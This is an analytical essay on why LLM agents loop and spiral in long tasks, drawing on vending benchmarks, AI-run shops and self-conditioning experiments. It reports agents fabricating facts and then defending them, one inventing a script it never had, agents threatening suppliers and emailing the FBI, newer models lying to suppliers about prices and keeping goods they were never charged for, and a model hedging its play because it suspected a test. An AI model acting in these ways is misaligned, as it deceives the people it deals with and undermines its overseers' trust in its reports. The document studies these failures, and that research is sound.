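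Sonnet complained about the fee because it also falsely believed it had closed the business. It had no tool for doing so, and no one had confirmed the closure. Its own email called the disputed charge the "daily fee", the same fee it had paid from the start, which clearly implied that the business was still open. As with the failed restock, the agent treated evidence that it was wrong as grounds for an accusation. By the time it wrote to the FBI, it had misjudged the delivery, the bankruptcy rule and the closure, and each mistake had made the next seem more plausible.

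The misread delivery explains very little of o3-mini's failure. A false belief about where some goods are has no bearing on the format of a tool call, and a correct belief would not have rescued the run once the agent could no longer act on it. In one Gemini 1.5 Pro run, the agent also failed at first to see that its orders had not arrived, but it then wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when about half of its starting money was still in the account. A single balance check would have corrected this error, whatever had happened to the delivery.

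### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson argue that the amount of text the models had to process does not fully explain their failures in these long runs. The models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, but the harness never gave them more than 30,000. Most models kept selling for some time after this memory filled and the input stopped growing. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day memory filled was only 0.167.

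| Model | Mean day sales stopped | Mean day memory filled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |

The size of the correlation depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without that model it rises to about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and lowest scores are also identical, as one would expect if only one run counted.

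A correlation of 0.81 would not show that memory causes the failures either, because both columns count simulated days. An agent that makes few calls a day takes more days to fill its memory, and it also reaches a later day before anything goes wrong. The two figures would rise together even if memory had no effect.

The difference between the two days is more useful, but only for a narrower question than the paper's abstract implies. Once the memory is full, the input stops growing and the oldest messages start to drop out. Seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after that point. This counts against the idea that they failed because their input kept growing, but it is compatible with the idea that they lost something they needed, such as a supplier's address or the record of an open order. Backlund and Petersson list forgotten orders among the ways in which runs derailed.

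They also tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. It did worst with the largest, and used its note-taking tools about equally often with all three. If lost information were the main problem, a larger memory should have helped. But they tested only this one weak model, with five runs per setting, and in the standard setting just two of the five runs ended with more than they started with, so one lucky or unlucky run could have changed the order.

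The runs are better evidence that an agent can break down well before its memory is full. An agent can misread a delivery with its first order, and Haiku's sales stopped on day 8 on average, more than three weeks before its memory filled. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview with Petersson and Backlund, one of the hosts asked whether such breakdowns happen near the end of the context. The guests answered that in this benchmark the context was a sliding window of constant size. The other host suggested that repetition could be to blame, since an agent that keeps trying to quit sees the same $2 charge perhaps thirty times. The problem would then be the content of the context rather than its length. The memory experiments did not test this explanation.

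### Did the setup feed the spirals?

The simulation arguably drove the agents to this behavior. The confirmation email gave a date but no time, so it was easy to assume wrongly that the goods would be there in the morning. Agents received the reminder to continue even after they had concluded that there was nothing left to do. They could not close the business or ask a superior for help. Petersson confirmed in the interview that the agent had no option to stop, and that the FBI never replied because nobody had programmed it to.

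The delivery notice gave a date but no hour. Models from three rival companies misread it in the same way, which suggests that the environment was partly responsible. However, real shops also get delivery dates without an hour, and here a second email announced that the goods had arrived. The ambiguity can explain why an agent tried to restock too early, but not why it didn't try again in the afternoon.

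The reminder doesn't explain well how the escalation began, because the harness sent it only after a message without a tool call. Sonnet's emails to the executives and the FBI were tool calls, and so were Haiku's threats. In the part of Sonnet's run that Backlund and Petersson reproduce, the first reminder comes after the email to the FBI. The reminders probably do explain much of what followed. Sonnet had given its final answer at message 391, and the run would have ended there without further prompting. But it continued for almost 700 more messages, which include all the passages about crime databases and the laws of physics.

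The reminder didn't help o3-mini because it told the agent to use its tools, which the agent was evidently already trying to do. Pointing out that the last message contained no valid tool call would have identified the fault and might have ended the loop after one round.

The lack of an exit also affects how to judge Sonnet. Petersson described the agent as giving up to save its remaining money, which is a defensible business decision. An agent that stopped at $476 would have beaten the average result of four of the nine models. If Sonnet had been able to resign, the run would have been recorded as an overcautious failure, and few people would have heard of it.

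Financial pressure seems less important. Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee in some runs with GPT-4o mini, and sales did not improve. The agent appeared to get stuck in a loop of waiting for one day after another, even without any threat of bankruptcy. They did not test whether a model that tends to escalate, like Haiku, would have stayed calmer without the fee.

The same setup produced good runs, which also counts against the critic. In its best run, Sonnet tracked stock and average daily sales for each product and found that it sold more on weekends, which the human player never noticed. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered although nothing in its environment had changed. The setup probably made the first mistake likely and the final stage long, while the escalation in between came mostly from the models. No one has rerun these models with clearer notices and a way to resign, so how much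 the setup and the models each contributed is a matter of judgement.

### Do current models still derail?

Andon Labs has since retired the first version. *Vending-Bench 2*, released in 2025, runs for a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Andon Labs made the business harder by drawing on its experience with real vending machines, including Project Vend at Anthropic's office. Deliveries can now be late, reliable suppliers can go bankrupt, dishonest ones try to exploit the agent, and customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

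These changes make it hard to use the new version to test the critic's argument. Late deliveries give the agent more chances to misread its situation, while the reminders make it easier to check again later. The instructions still state that the company will provide no help. They also state that goods register in storage automatically when they arrive, so the agent has been told exactly where to look. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and some of the improvement since 2025 may come from the better harness.

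The strongest models no longer break down in this simulation. GPT-6 Astra leads the table with an average of $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 is second among the listed models with $11,182. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the first version every model's tool use fell over time. Backlund said in the interview that the earlier models "crashed out earlier" and that current ones survive the full year all the time.

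The published averages allow a rough check on this. If four of a model's five runs went equally well and the fifth ended with almost nothing, the standard error would be about 25% of the average, and the standard deviation would be more than twice that. The largest margin Andon Labs gives for any of the top ten models is 19%. Whether the margins are standard errors or standard deviations, none of these models can have had a run that collapsed the way Sonnet's did. The figures don't rule out a shorter spiral from which the agent recovered at some cost.

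Newer results are mostly consistent with this. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), the three models averaged $9,235, $14,428 and $10,537, respectively, over six runs each. But Grok 4.3, an earlier model in the same comparison, started with $500 and ended with $35 on average. Either spirals or bad trading could explain the loss. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer vending benchmark, notes more generally that it is hard to tell from final outcomes why an agent succeeded or failed.

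Andon Labs now describes a different kind of misconduct. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds. This behavior is dishonest, but the agents were acting on an accurate picture of their business and pursuing profit, whereas Haiku's threats did not help even Haiku.

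A newer model's behavior looks closer to a misreading of its situation. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 spent the simulated year wondering whether it was being tested. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a setup and that customer complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it finished twelfth. Its suspicion was correct in one sense, since the business is a simulation and the benchmark does include failing suppliers and refund demands.

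Fable 5.2 also recalled details of the original paper, including the values that determine how well each product sells. A model trained on the paper may also have learned about the delivery trap, in which case its good behavior on the morning of a delivery would be weaker evidence of how it handles an undocumented misunderstanding.

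## Escalation in a real shop run by Claude

Andon Labs also put agents in charge of real shops, where the customers are people and events are not scripted. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the results. The founders of Andon Labs told Latent Space that they built the first version in about three days because they could reuse almost all of the simulation's code.

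Claudius chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesalers. The full history would not fit in Claudius's context, so it kept notes. Claudius lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost, and did not reliably learn from corrections. For example, after an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, then offered them again within days.

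### The identity episode

On 31 March 2025, Claudius made a mistake about a conversation, and by the next morning it was claiming to be a person:

1. In the afternoon, Claudius referred to a discussion of restocking plans with Sarah at Andon Labs. Nobody called Sarah worked there, and the discussion had never happened.
2. An Andon Labs employee pointed this out. Claudius responded by threatening to find another restocking service.
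3. During the exchanges that night, Claudius claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*.
4. On the morning of 1 April, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.
5. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.
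6. Claudius noticed the date. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security, also invented, in which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke.
7. It gave the employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to work.

The email tool could not send real emails, so the warnings presumably never reached security.

Most of this fits the definition of a spiral. The perceived failure was a colleague's contradiction, and the stakes rose from a restocking plan to a threatened break with a supplier and then to a security alert. The subject also moved from stock to Claudius's identity. The promised deliveries fit less well, because delivering goods is still shop work. It is also unclear whether Claudius claimed to be a person in response to the correction. Its story about attending the contract signing suggests a link, since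 it supports the claim to know people at Andon Labs, but Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the confusion.

No tool had failed, and nothing in the shop was late or missing. In the simulated vending runs, the false belief came from a real delivery date and would come true within hours, so waiting could resolve it, but Claudius's belief in Sarah would stay false however long it waited. Claudius could have searched its notes for her, but an agent that loses its older history can't easily tell a forgotten conversation from one that never happened. The best evidence was the word of someone who knew who worked at Andon Labs. Claudius could have checked its claim to be a person far more easily, because its instructions included the words "You are a digital agent".

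Both agents responded to correction by turning against the person best placed to put them right. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept accusing a supplier of cheating it after the supplier denied doing so, and Claudius threatened to replace the company whose employee had corrected it.

An agent can defend a fabrication without spiraling. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers its vending machines at several companies, describes an agent using GPT-5 that claimed to have a script for filling an Amazon shopping cart. When an employee doubted this, the agent made up a name for the script and a list of its inputs. After the employee threatened to replace the model or shut the system down, the agent said it would stop using the script but never admitted that the script did not exist. It stayed polite and kept working on the customer's order throughout.

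### Was it a recovery?

Claudius resumed normal work and again believed, correctly, that it was not a person, which it needed to know to do its job. But the recovery was fragile because it depended on another false belief, the April Fool's story. Claudius could have used that story on only one day of the year, and it explained why Claudius had claimed to be human but not where Sarah had come from. The notes that the agent relied on for its memory also now contained a false record of a meeting with security staff.

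Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in the simulation by drawing a correct inference from the date of an email, and the same reasoning would work again after the next late delivery. Claudius's episode ended without any comparable correction of the original mistake.

Claudius had some grounds for suspecting a deception, because its instructions falsely described its Slack messages as email. The instructions also described it as the owner of the business and gave it a name and a home office. These details may have made it easier for Claudius to slip into a human role, but no one reran the shop without them to test this.

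One episode in about a month is very weak evidence of how often such episodes happen. If they happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% range runs from one in about 40 months to more than one a week. That range also assumes that the month was a fair sample, but people are more likely to write about a shop where something strange happens. Anthropic declines to predict from this one example that AI-run businesses will be full of identity crises. The case does show that an agent can spiral without a broken tool and outside a simulation.

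### Two agents with no customers

Phase two used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders and a view of what each item had cost. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on and that the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports no second identity crisis. But it changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts, so it is unclear how much each of these contributed to the improvement.

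Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

At night the two agents sometimes wrote to each other until morning, and their messages drifted from business into "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work that had brought in $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius repeated the slogans in capitals and added what it called an ultimate final confirmation. The messages moved away from the task much as they do in a spiral, but this was not a spiral as defined here because nothing had failed.

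Cash and Claudius could do this to each other because each agent's messages became part of the other's context. During the day, that context also included customers' requests for snacks. At night there was little else to respond to, and even a farewell was a new message for the other agent to answer. Petersson suggested in the interview that after hours of these messages the context "fills up with them", and both models go back to being the agreeable assistants they were trained to be. Anthropic adds that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

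A toy calculation shows why an outside voice could matter. Suppose each agent writes 10% more excitedly than the average of what it has just read. If it reads only the other agent, the excitement grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, over 20 messages. Now suppose that a fifth of what it reads comes from customers who write at a constant, ordinary level b. If xₜ is the excitement of message t, then

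xₜ₊₁ = 1.1 × (0.8xₜ + 0.2b)

and the excitement levels off at about 1.8b. With these invented numbers, any outside share above roughly 9% is enough to stop unlimited growth.

Outside feedback has to be calm to help, though. Andon Labs describes an agent that sold everything for $1 during a "Happy Hour" while customers cheered it on, and even agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. The orders would have cost about $493,000 to fill and brought in $40. A question about whether the promotion was financially viable led the agent to ask Andon Labs for guidance, and it eventually cancelled the orders.

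The tendency may also be specific to certain models. Anthropic compares the overnight messages to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had already documented in Claude 4. If a model-specific tendency is the main cause, pairing Claude with a different model might break the pattern even with no customers around. Anthropic eventually stopped the nightly rambling with more forceful instructions.

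The founders told Latent Space in 2026 that newer models divided the work more sensibly, with Cash running new projects and Claudius handling daily requests. They still had misunderstandings, as when Cash told Claudius not to buy an item, but Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message until the checkout was finished. Cash accused Claudius of disobeying orders for the third time and said that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

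### Refunds that nobody processed

Andon Labs' August 2025 safety report covers seven machines, six models and more than 500 users. It finds that many models drift into grandiose language over time, especially when writing to other agents, and that the sense of urgency can become so extreme that the models stop using their tools efficiently.

The clearest case began with customers asking for refunds. Andon Labs' staff handle these by hand, and they did not answer for a while. An agent acting as CEO, running on Claude Sonnet 4, noted that more than 30 minutes had passed without a response. In its reasoning, it then declared a nuclear payment apocalypse in which the payment system had been annihilated and the "empire" destroyed. It also created many notes and tasks in the same language, with practically no content.

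This case resembles the misread delivery more than the Sarah episode does. The refund task was in fact blocked, just as the goods were in fact missing from storage, and the agent mistook a delay for a permanent loss. It could have told the customers that their refunds would take longer. Its notes may also have prolonged the crisis, since an agent can reread its own alarmed notes and mistake them for new evidence, even without a second agent to reinforce the alarm.

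Andon Labs reports that although models talked of empires, none took any power-seeking action. However, its report is probably not independent of Anthropic's. Both describe a business called Vendings and Stuff and a CEO agent above two other agents, so some of the incidents may come from the same agents.

### A robot that could not dock

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could direct a small wheeled robot through household errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people steering the same robot completed 95%. The best-known episode happened outside the scored tests, during early development, when the robot's battery was running down and its charging dock malfunctioned.

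Claude 3.5 Sonnet was controlling the robot, and its instruction was to redock. After the first attempt failed, it sensibly reported that docking had timed out, that the battery was at 19% and that a person might need to move the robot. It gave similar advice after the second failure. Each time, it asked whether to try again and was told only to redock. By what it called loop 21, it was announcing a kernel panic and declaring that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". It wrote loop 22 as an existential crisis, loop 23 as a therapy session for the robot's "docking anxiety", loop 24 as a play and loop 25 as a musical with reviews.

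Unlike Claudius, this agent understood its problem from the start. It asked for the right kind of help, but the next message did not address the request. This sort of drift can therefore occur without a false belief. In loop 25, the text still gives the battery as 19%, the voltage as 14.11 and the current as −0.91, the same figures as after the second attempt. A discharging battery would normally show some change, so the agent may have been copying old readings instead of taking new ones.

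Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt, but never produced anything close to the musical. They also put models under pressure with a low battery and an apparently broken charger, offering to fix the charger in exchange for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop, while GPT-5 withheld the picture but gave the laptop's location. Without the same requests on a full battery for comparison, we can't tell whether the pressure changed either model's answer. Claude also may not have recognized the document as confidential.

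### Shops, radio stations and a café in 2026

Longer deployments have since given agents more time to go wrong. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes an Andon Labs experiment in which Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each received the same starting prompt, a $20 budget and control of a station. The results ranged from competent to unhinged. Because the prompt was identical, the differences are hard to attribute to the instructions alone. But each model ran only one station, and over six months an early chance event could have led it in a direction that another run of the same model would not take.

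In San Francisco, an agent called Luna manages a shop with human staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. When someone asked whether the shop was open one weekend, Luna replied that it was closing at weekends to let the team recharge. According to the Latent Space interview, its scheduling tool showed people due to work. Luna had stopped using the tool and lost track of the schedule in its own files, and it then gave a considerate reason for closing. That explanation was as unfounded as Claudius's April Fool's story but far more believable, so a customer would have had no reason to question it.

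Luna also lost track of its own rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written.

An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since April. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. In both cases, Mona changed the plan without questioning whether the café should use the ingredient at all.

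Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes such purchases to old orders dropping out of the model's context, which leaves it with no record of them (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). That would explain repeat orders better than it explains canned tomatoes, which no dish on the menu used. By May, the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found in November that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

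## Why mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes

Claudius and Seymour Cash kept each other going through the night because each agent's messages became part of the other's context. An agent working alone also reads its own earlier output, including its mistakes, at every step, and several experiments show that this can make further mistakes more likely. It is less clear how much this explains fix loops, because the best-controlled experiments use tasks much simpler than repairing software and suggest that thinking models, which write out reasoning before they answer, are largely protected from the effect.

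### If every error were independent

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing H steps is then pᴴ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call H the horizon length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. For s = 0.5, an agent that is right on 99% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that is right on 99.9% has a horizon of 693. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on a test of single questions, but it could allow an agent that works for an hour to work all day.

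The formula is a poor guide to loops, though. It treats the first mistake as the end of the run, but real agents often recover, and loops depend on how the agent performs after a mistake. The formula also assumes a constant error rate. At 1%, the chance that the next three steps all go wrong is one in a million, yet the agent using Devstral failed 183 times to replace text in one file.

Mistakes can cluster because the agent has reached a step it can't do, or because the failures in its context are making it perform worse. Task difficulty again makes these causes hard to tell apart in logs of ordinary runs.

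*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models an agent that has one error rate on its first attempt and a higher one after any failed attempt. Yang fits the model to data from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three, and Yang infers that a failed attempt multiplies the error rate per step by about seven. The model fits these data almost perfectly, but only because Yang set the higher rate to match the 81.2%, the only figure left to explain.

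Yang also gives results for agents that started every retry from scratch. One of them, OpenHands, solved 26.8% of its tasks on the first attempt and 44.1% within five. If its attempts had been independent, it would have been expected to solve 79.0% within five. Its context contained no earlier failed attempts, so hard tasks alone can produce a gap even larger than Verdent's.

### The running-sum experiment

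To measure the effect of earlier mistakes, an experiment has to keep the step the same and change only the history. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its value, add it to a running total and reply with the new total.

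The models first ran normally, without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, which is easier than the rest because the total starts at zero and there is nothing to add. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. By the formula, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. In separate tests, the models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers, so most of the difficulty was in keeping track of the total.

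Accuracy also kept falling as the run went on, possibly because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's mistakes. To separate these two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so a model that added the right value to a wrong total still got credit.

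Even when the whole history was correct, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that length alone reduced their accuracy. Larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. When the history contained mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was lower, and it kept falling as the share of mistakes rose, even in the largest models. The number of turns was the same in every case, so length cannot explain the difference.

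Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. The experimenters wrote the errors, but the transcript presented them as the model's own. The proposed explanation is that training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and a series of wrong totals is likely to be followed by another. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which may be why increasing model size does not help here.

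The thinking versions of Qwen3 did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Thinking models receive extra training that rewards them for solving the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The experimenters also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh and its reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers. Gemma3 models, which are not thinking models, still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step.

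Earlier answers are unusually easy to ignore in the running sum task. Every word named so far is still in the prompt, so a model can add up all the values again instead of relying on its last total. A coding agent can't disregard its history in the same way, because its earlier edits have changed the files it is working on.

Sinha and colleagues also limited Gemma3 12B to its most recent turns, and it stayed accurate for longer, especially when the window was small. That fits self-conditioning, but a small window also shortens the context, so the test does not separate self-conditioning from the effect of context length. Limiting the window works only because the model needs nothing from its history except the last total. With a small window, an agent repairing software would lose the record of what it had tried. Chen and colleagues found that deleting the record of the latest call raised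 Qwen3-8B's rate of immediate repeats from 3.3% to 48.8%.

Asking the models to check their previous total before each new answer gave mixed results. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks took up so much text that the models ran out of context sooner, and their performance then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself.

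### A wrong number that stays wrong

A model can also carry one wrong value forward without making any new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, with thinking turned off. The model processed a ledger one record at a time and had to start each reply with the number of records so far. Without intervention, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps.

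Around step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's latest reply. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. In a second set of 20 runs, a reminder of the correct count came before every later message, and the model returned to the correct count within two steps every time.

This differs from self-conditioning because the model kept adding one correctly at every step, so it made no further mistakes under the running-sum experiment's scoring. It is closer to the false belief about the delivery in the vending simulation. The error's persistence is unsurprising, because the task required the model to continue from its previous number and nothing in the ledger contradicted that number. The vending agents had less reason to persist, since they had received an error message showing that the goods were not there.

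Serval then made the task harder by placing a block of irrelevant text before every message. The model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs. It never miscounted when the correct count was repeated at every step, but it miscounted in 19 of 20 runs when neutral text of the same length was used instead. A single reminder just after the first miscount was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 4 stayed correct until the end, 5 never recovered, and the other 6 relapsed or ended too soon to tell.

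These results all come from one small model and a counter that only goes up by one. The reminders came from an experimenter who knew the right answer, whereas a working agent would need a reliable source for it. The vending agents had one, a tool that lists what is in storage. Serval's results suggest that an agent should check such a source regularly, because one correction may not outweigh a long history of wrong values.

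Serval also found signs that errors can increase without any earlier mistakes. The model had to flag records it had seen before. Among steps with no earlier mistakes of any kind in the run, its error rate on this task rose from about 0.1% in the first 200 steps to more than 1% later. This suggests that a rising error rate does not by itself prove self-conditioning, although the later rate is based on only five errors on each of two machines.

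### Repetition within generated text

Before agents became common, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied a related effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a model with 750 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it often got stuck repeating one sentence. By contrast, only about 0.02% of the sentences in the human-written training text repeated the one before.

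Xu and colleagues put the same sentence into the context up to 100 times in a row and measured the probability the model gave each word in the next repetition. After a single appearance, more than 90% of the words had become more likely. Their probability kept rising with further repetitions until it levelled off. Even strings of random words showed this effect, but ordinary sentences, which were already likely, reached a high probability faster. A model's own output is therefore especially prone to repetition, because models tend to generate text to which they already assign a high probability.

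Thinking models can get stuck in a similar way inside their reasoning, which Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) call circular reasoning. Their paper, *Circular Reasoning*, presents a test of 700 tasks that tend to provoke it, such as calculating a square root to many decimal places or analysing a logical paradox. Sometimes a model repeated a string of digits, and sometimes it repeated the statements of an argument.

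Loops of statements usually began at an impasse, when the model could not find a solution but kept looking. Its reasoning filled with sentences starting with "But" or "Wait", and the ideas began to repeat before the wording did. Once the wording also repeated, the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs how much each earlier word influences the next one) concentrated on the most recent text, which by then consisted of repetitions. The stage before the wording repeats is much like a fix loop in which an agent makes edits that look different but are all based on the same wrong hypothesis.

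### From arithmetic to repairs

The argument that self-conditioning causes fix loops can be set out like this:

1. A model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.
2. When a repair fails, the agent's context contains a mistake.
3. The effect found in arithmetic also applies to the choice of a repair.
4. The new mistakes resemble the old ones.
5. So a failed repair makes the agent more likely to try the same repair, or a similar one, again.

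The weakest step in this argument is the one from arithmetic to repairs. In the running-sum experiment, nobody told the model that its totals were wrong. A coding agent usually sees an error message or a failed test, which is a good reason to try something else. Repairs can also go wrong in many more ways than sums can, so a higher error rate could mean a wider variety of bad repairs.

For an agent to get stuck in a loop, a failed action has to become a likely next action. A higher error rate alone isn't enough. Suppose an agent's chance of a mistake is 1% plus b times the share of mistakes among the steps in its context. Its average error rate then settles at 1%/(1 − b), which is 2% if b is 0.5 and 10% if b is 0.9. An agent with a 10% error rate is unreliable, but it isn't stuck in a loop.

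Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three benchmarks. They estimate that failures resembling self-conditioning make up about 48% of the total in ALFWorld (a household simulation), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants). But they found these cases by looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent that couldn't do the task would do that too. The estimates show that repeated mistakes are common in failed runs, but not that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

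Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, comes closer to testing the argument. Gumaan compared how likely a model was to write a tool call that was bound to fail, before the attempt and after the harness had recorded the call and its error message. The failed call became more likely in all six models, and its average probability among four candidate calls rose from 6% to 54%. If the models had always picked the most likely next token, they would have written exactly that call in an average of 19% of cases after the failure, compared with none before it. The rate varied widely between models, and two of the six would never have written the call.

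Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement had little effect on how likely the model was to repeat a failed call, so most of the increase in repetition came from having the text of the call in the context. A more detailed error message did not measurably help either. After the same call failed a second time, the model was even more likely to write it again.

Gumaan found the same pattern with short Python programs that failed their tests. The error output pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program, but the pull towards copying it was typically about 61 times as strong. So for these models, a mistake in the context makes the same mistake more likely in a repair, even with explicit feedback.

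However, the largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the three tested on programs had at most half a billion. Within each model family, the larger model copied less. If this trend continued, the effect would vanish somewhere between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which models the calculation includes, but Gumaan warns against relying on such a long extrapolation. The faulty programs also differed from the correct ones by a single edit, so a model that copied a faulty program was also copying most of the right answer. Gumaan checked for this with tool calls and found that the correct call also became more likely, but by less than the failed one.

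Larger models have a related weakness. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) inserted wrong answers into a conversation as if the model had given them. After five such answers, accuracy on coding problems fell by an average of 36% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on spatial reasoning problems fell by a similar amount.

Nam and colleagues also gave seven small open models four-option science questions. When the context contained the same wrong answer ten times, between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong answers repeated it. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have repeated it 33% of the time. This supports the claim that new mistakes resemble old ones. But as in the running-sum experiment, the conversation contained no sign that the earlier answers were wrong, so the models may have treated them as settled.

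In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a fresh context changed how coding runs failed but did not raise their success rate, which was 1 in 20 without a fresh context and 0 in 20 with one. If failures in the context were the main obstacle, a fresh context should let many failing runs succeed, but these tasks were evidently so hard for the agent that the comparison has little power to detect a benefit. Restarts did help in Adnan and Kuhn's work, which used much easier problems.

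Some loops may occur without self-conditioning. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, the agent had to move the joints of a mechanical puzzle, and a failed move often left the puzzle unchanged, so the agent saw nothing new to suggest a different move. In the date-parser run, every test likewise returned the same message. A model that reasons the same way from the same evidence will reach the same conclusion, even if its earlier failures have no effect on it.

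The argument is therefore convincing for very small models and plausible for larger ones that do little thinking. But for many of the loops and spirals in the earlier cases, including the misread delivery, a better explanation seems to be that the agent believed something false and nothing in the context changed its mind.

### Thinking models that loop

Most of this evidence comes from models that do little or no thinking, while many current agents run on thinking models. Even if thinking cures self-conditioning, these agents still loop. Chen and colleagues found loops in Gemini 3.1 Pro, a thinking model, and Duan and colleagues found that thinking models are more prone than other models to loops of repeated statements. Duan's team tested six commercial models with thinking on and off, and the table shows the share of the 700 tasks in which each model got stuck.

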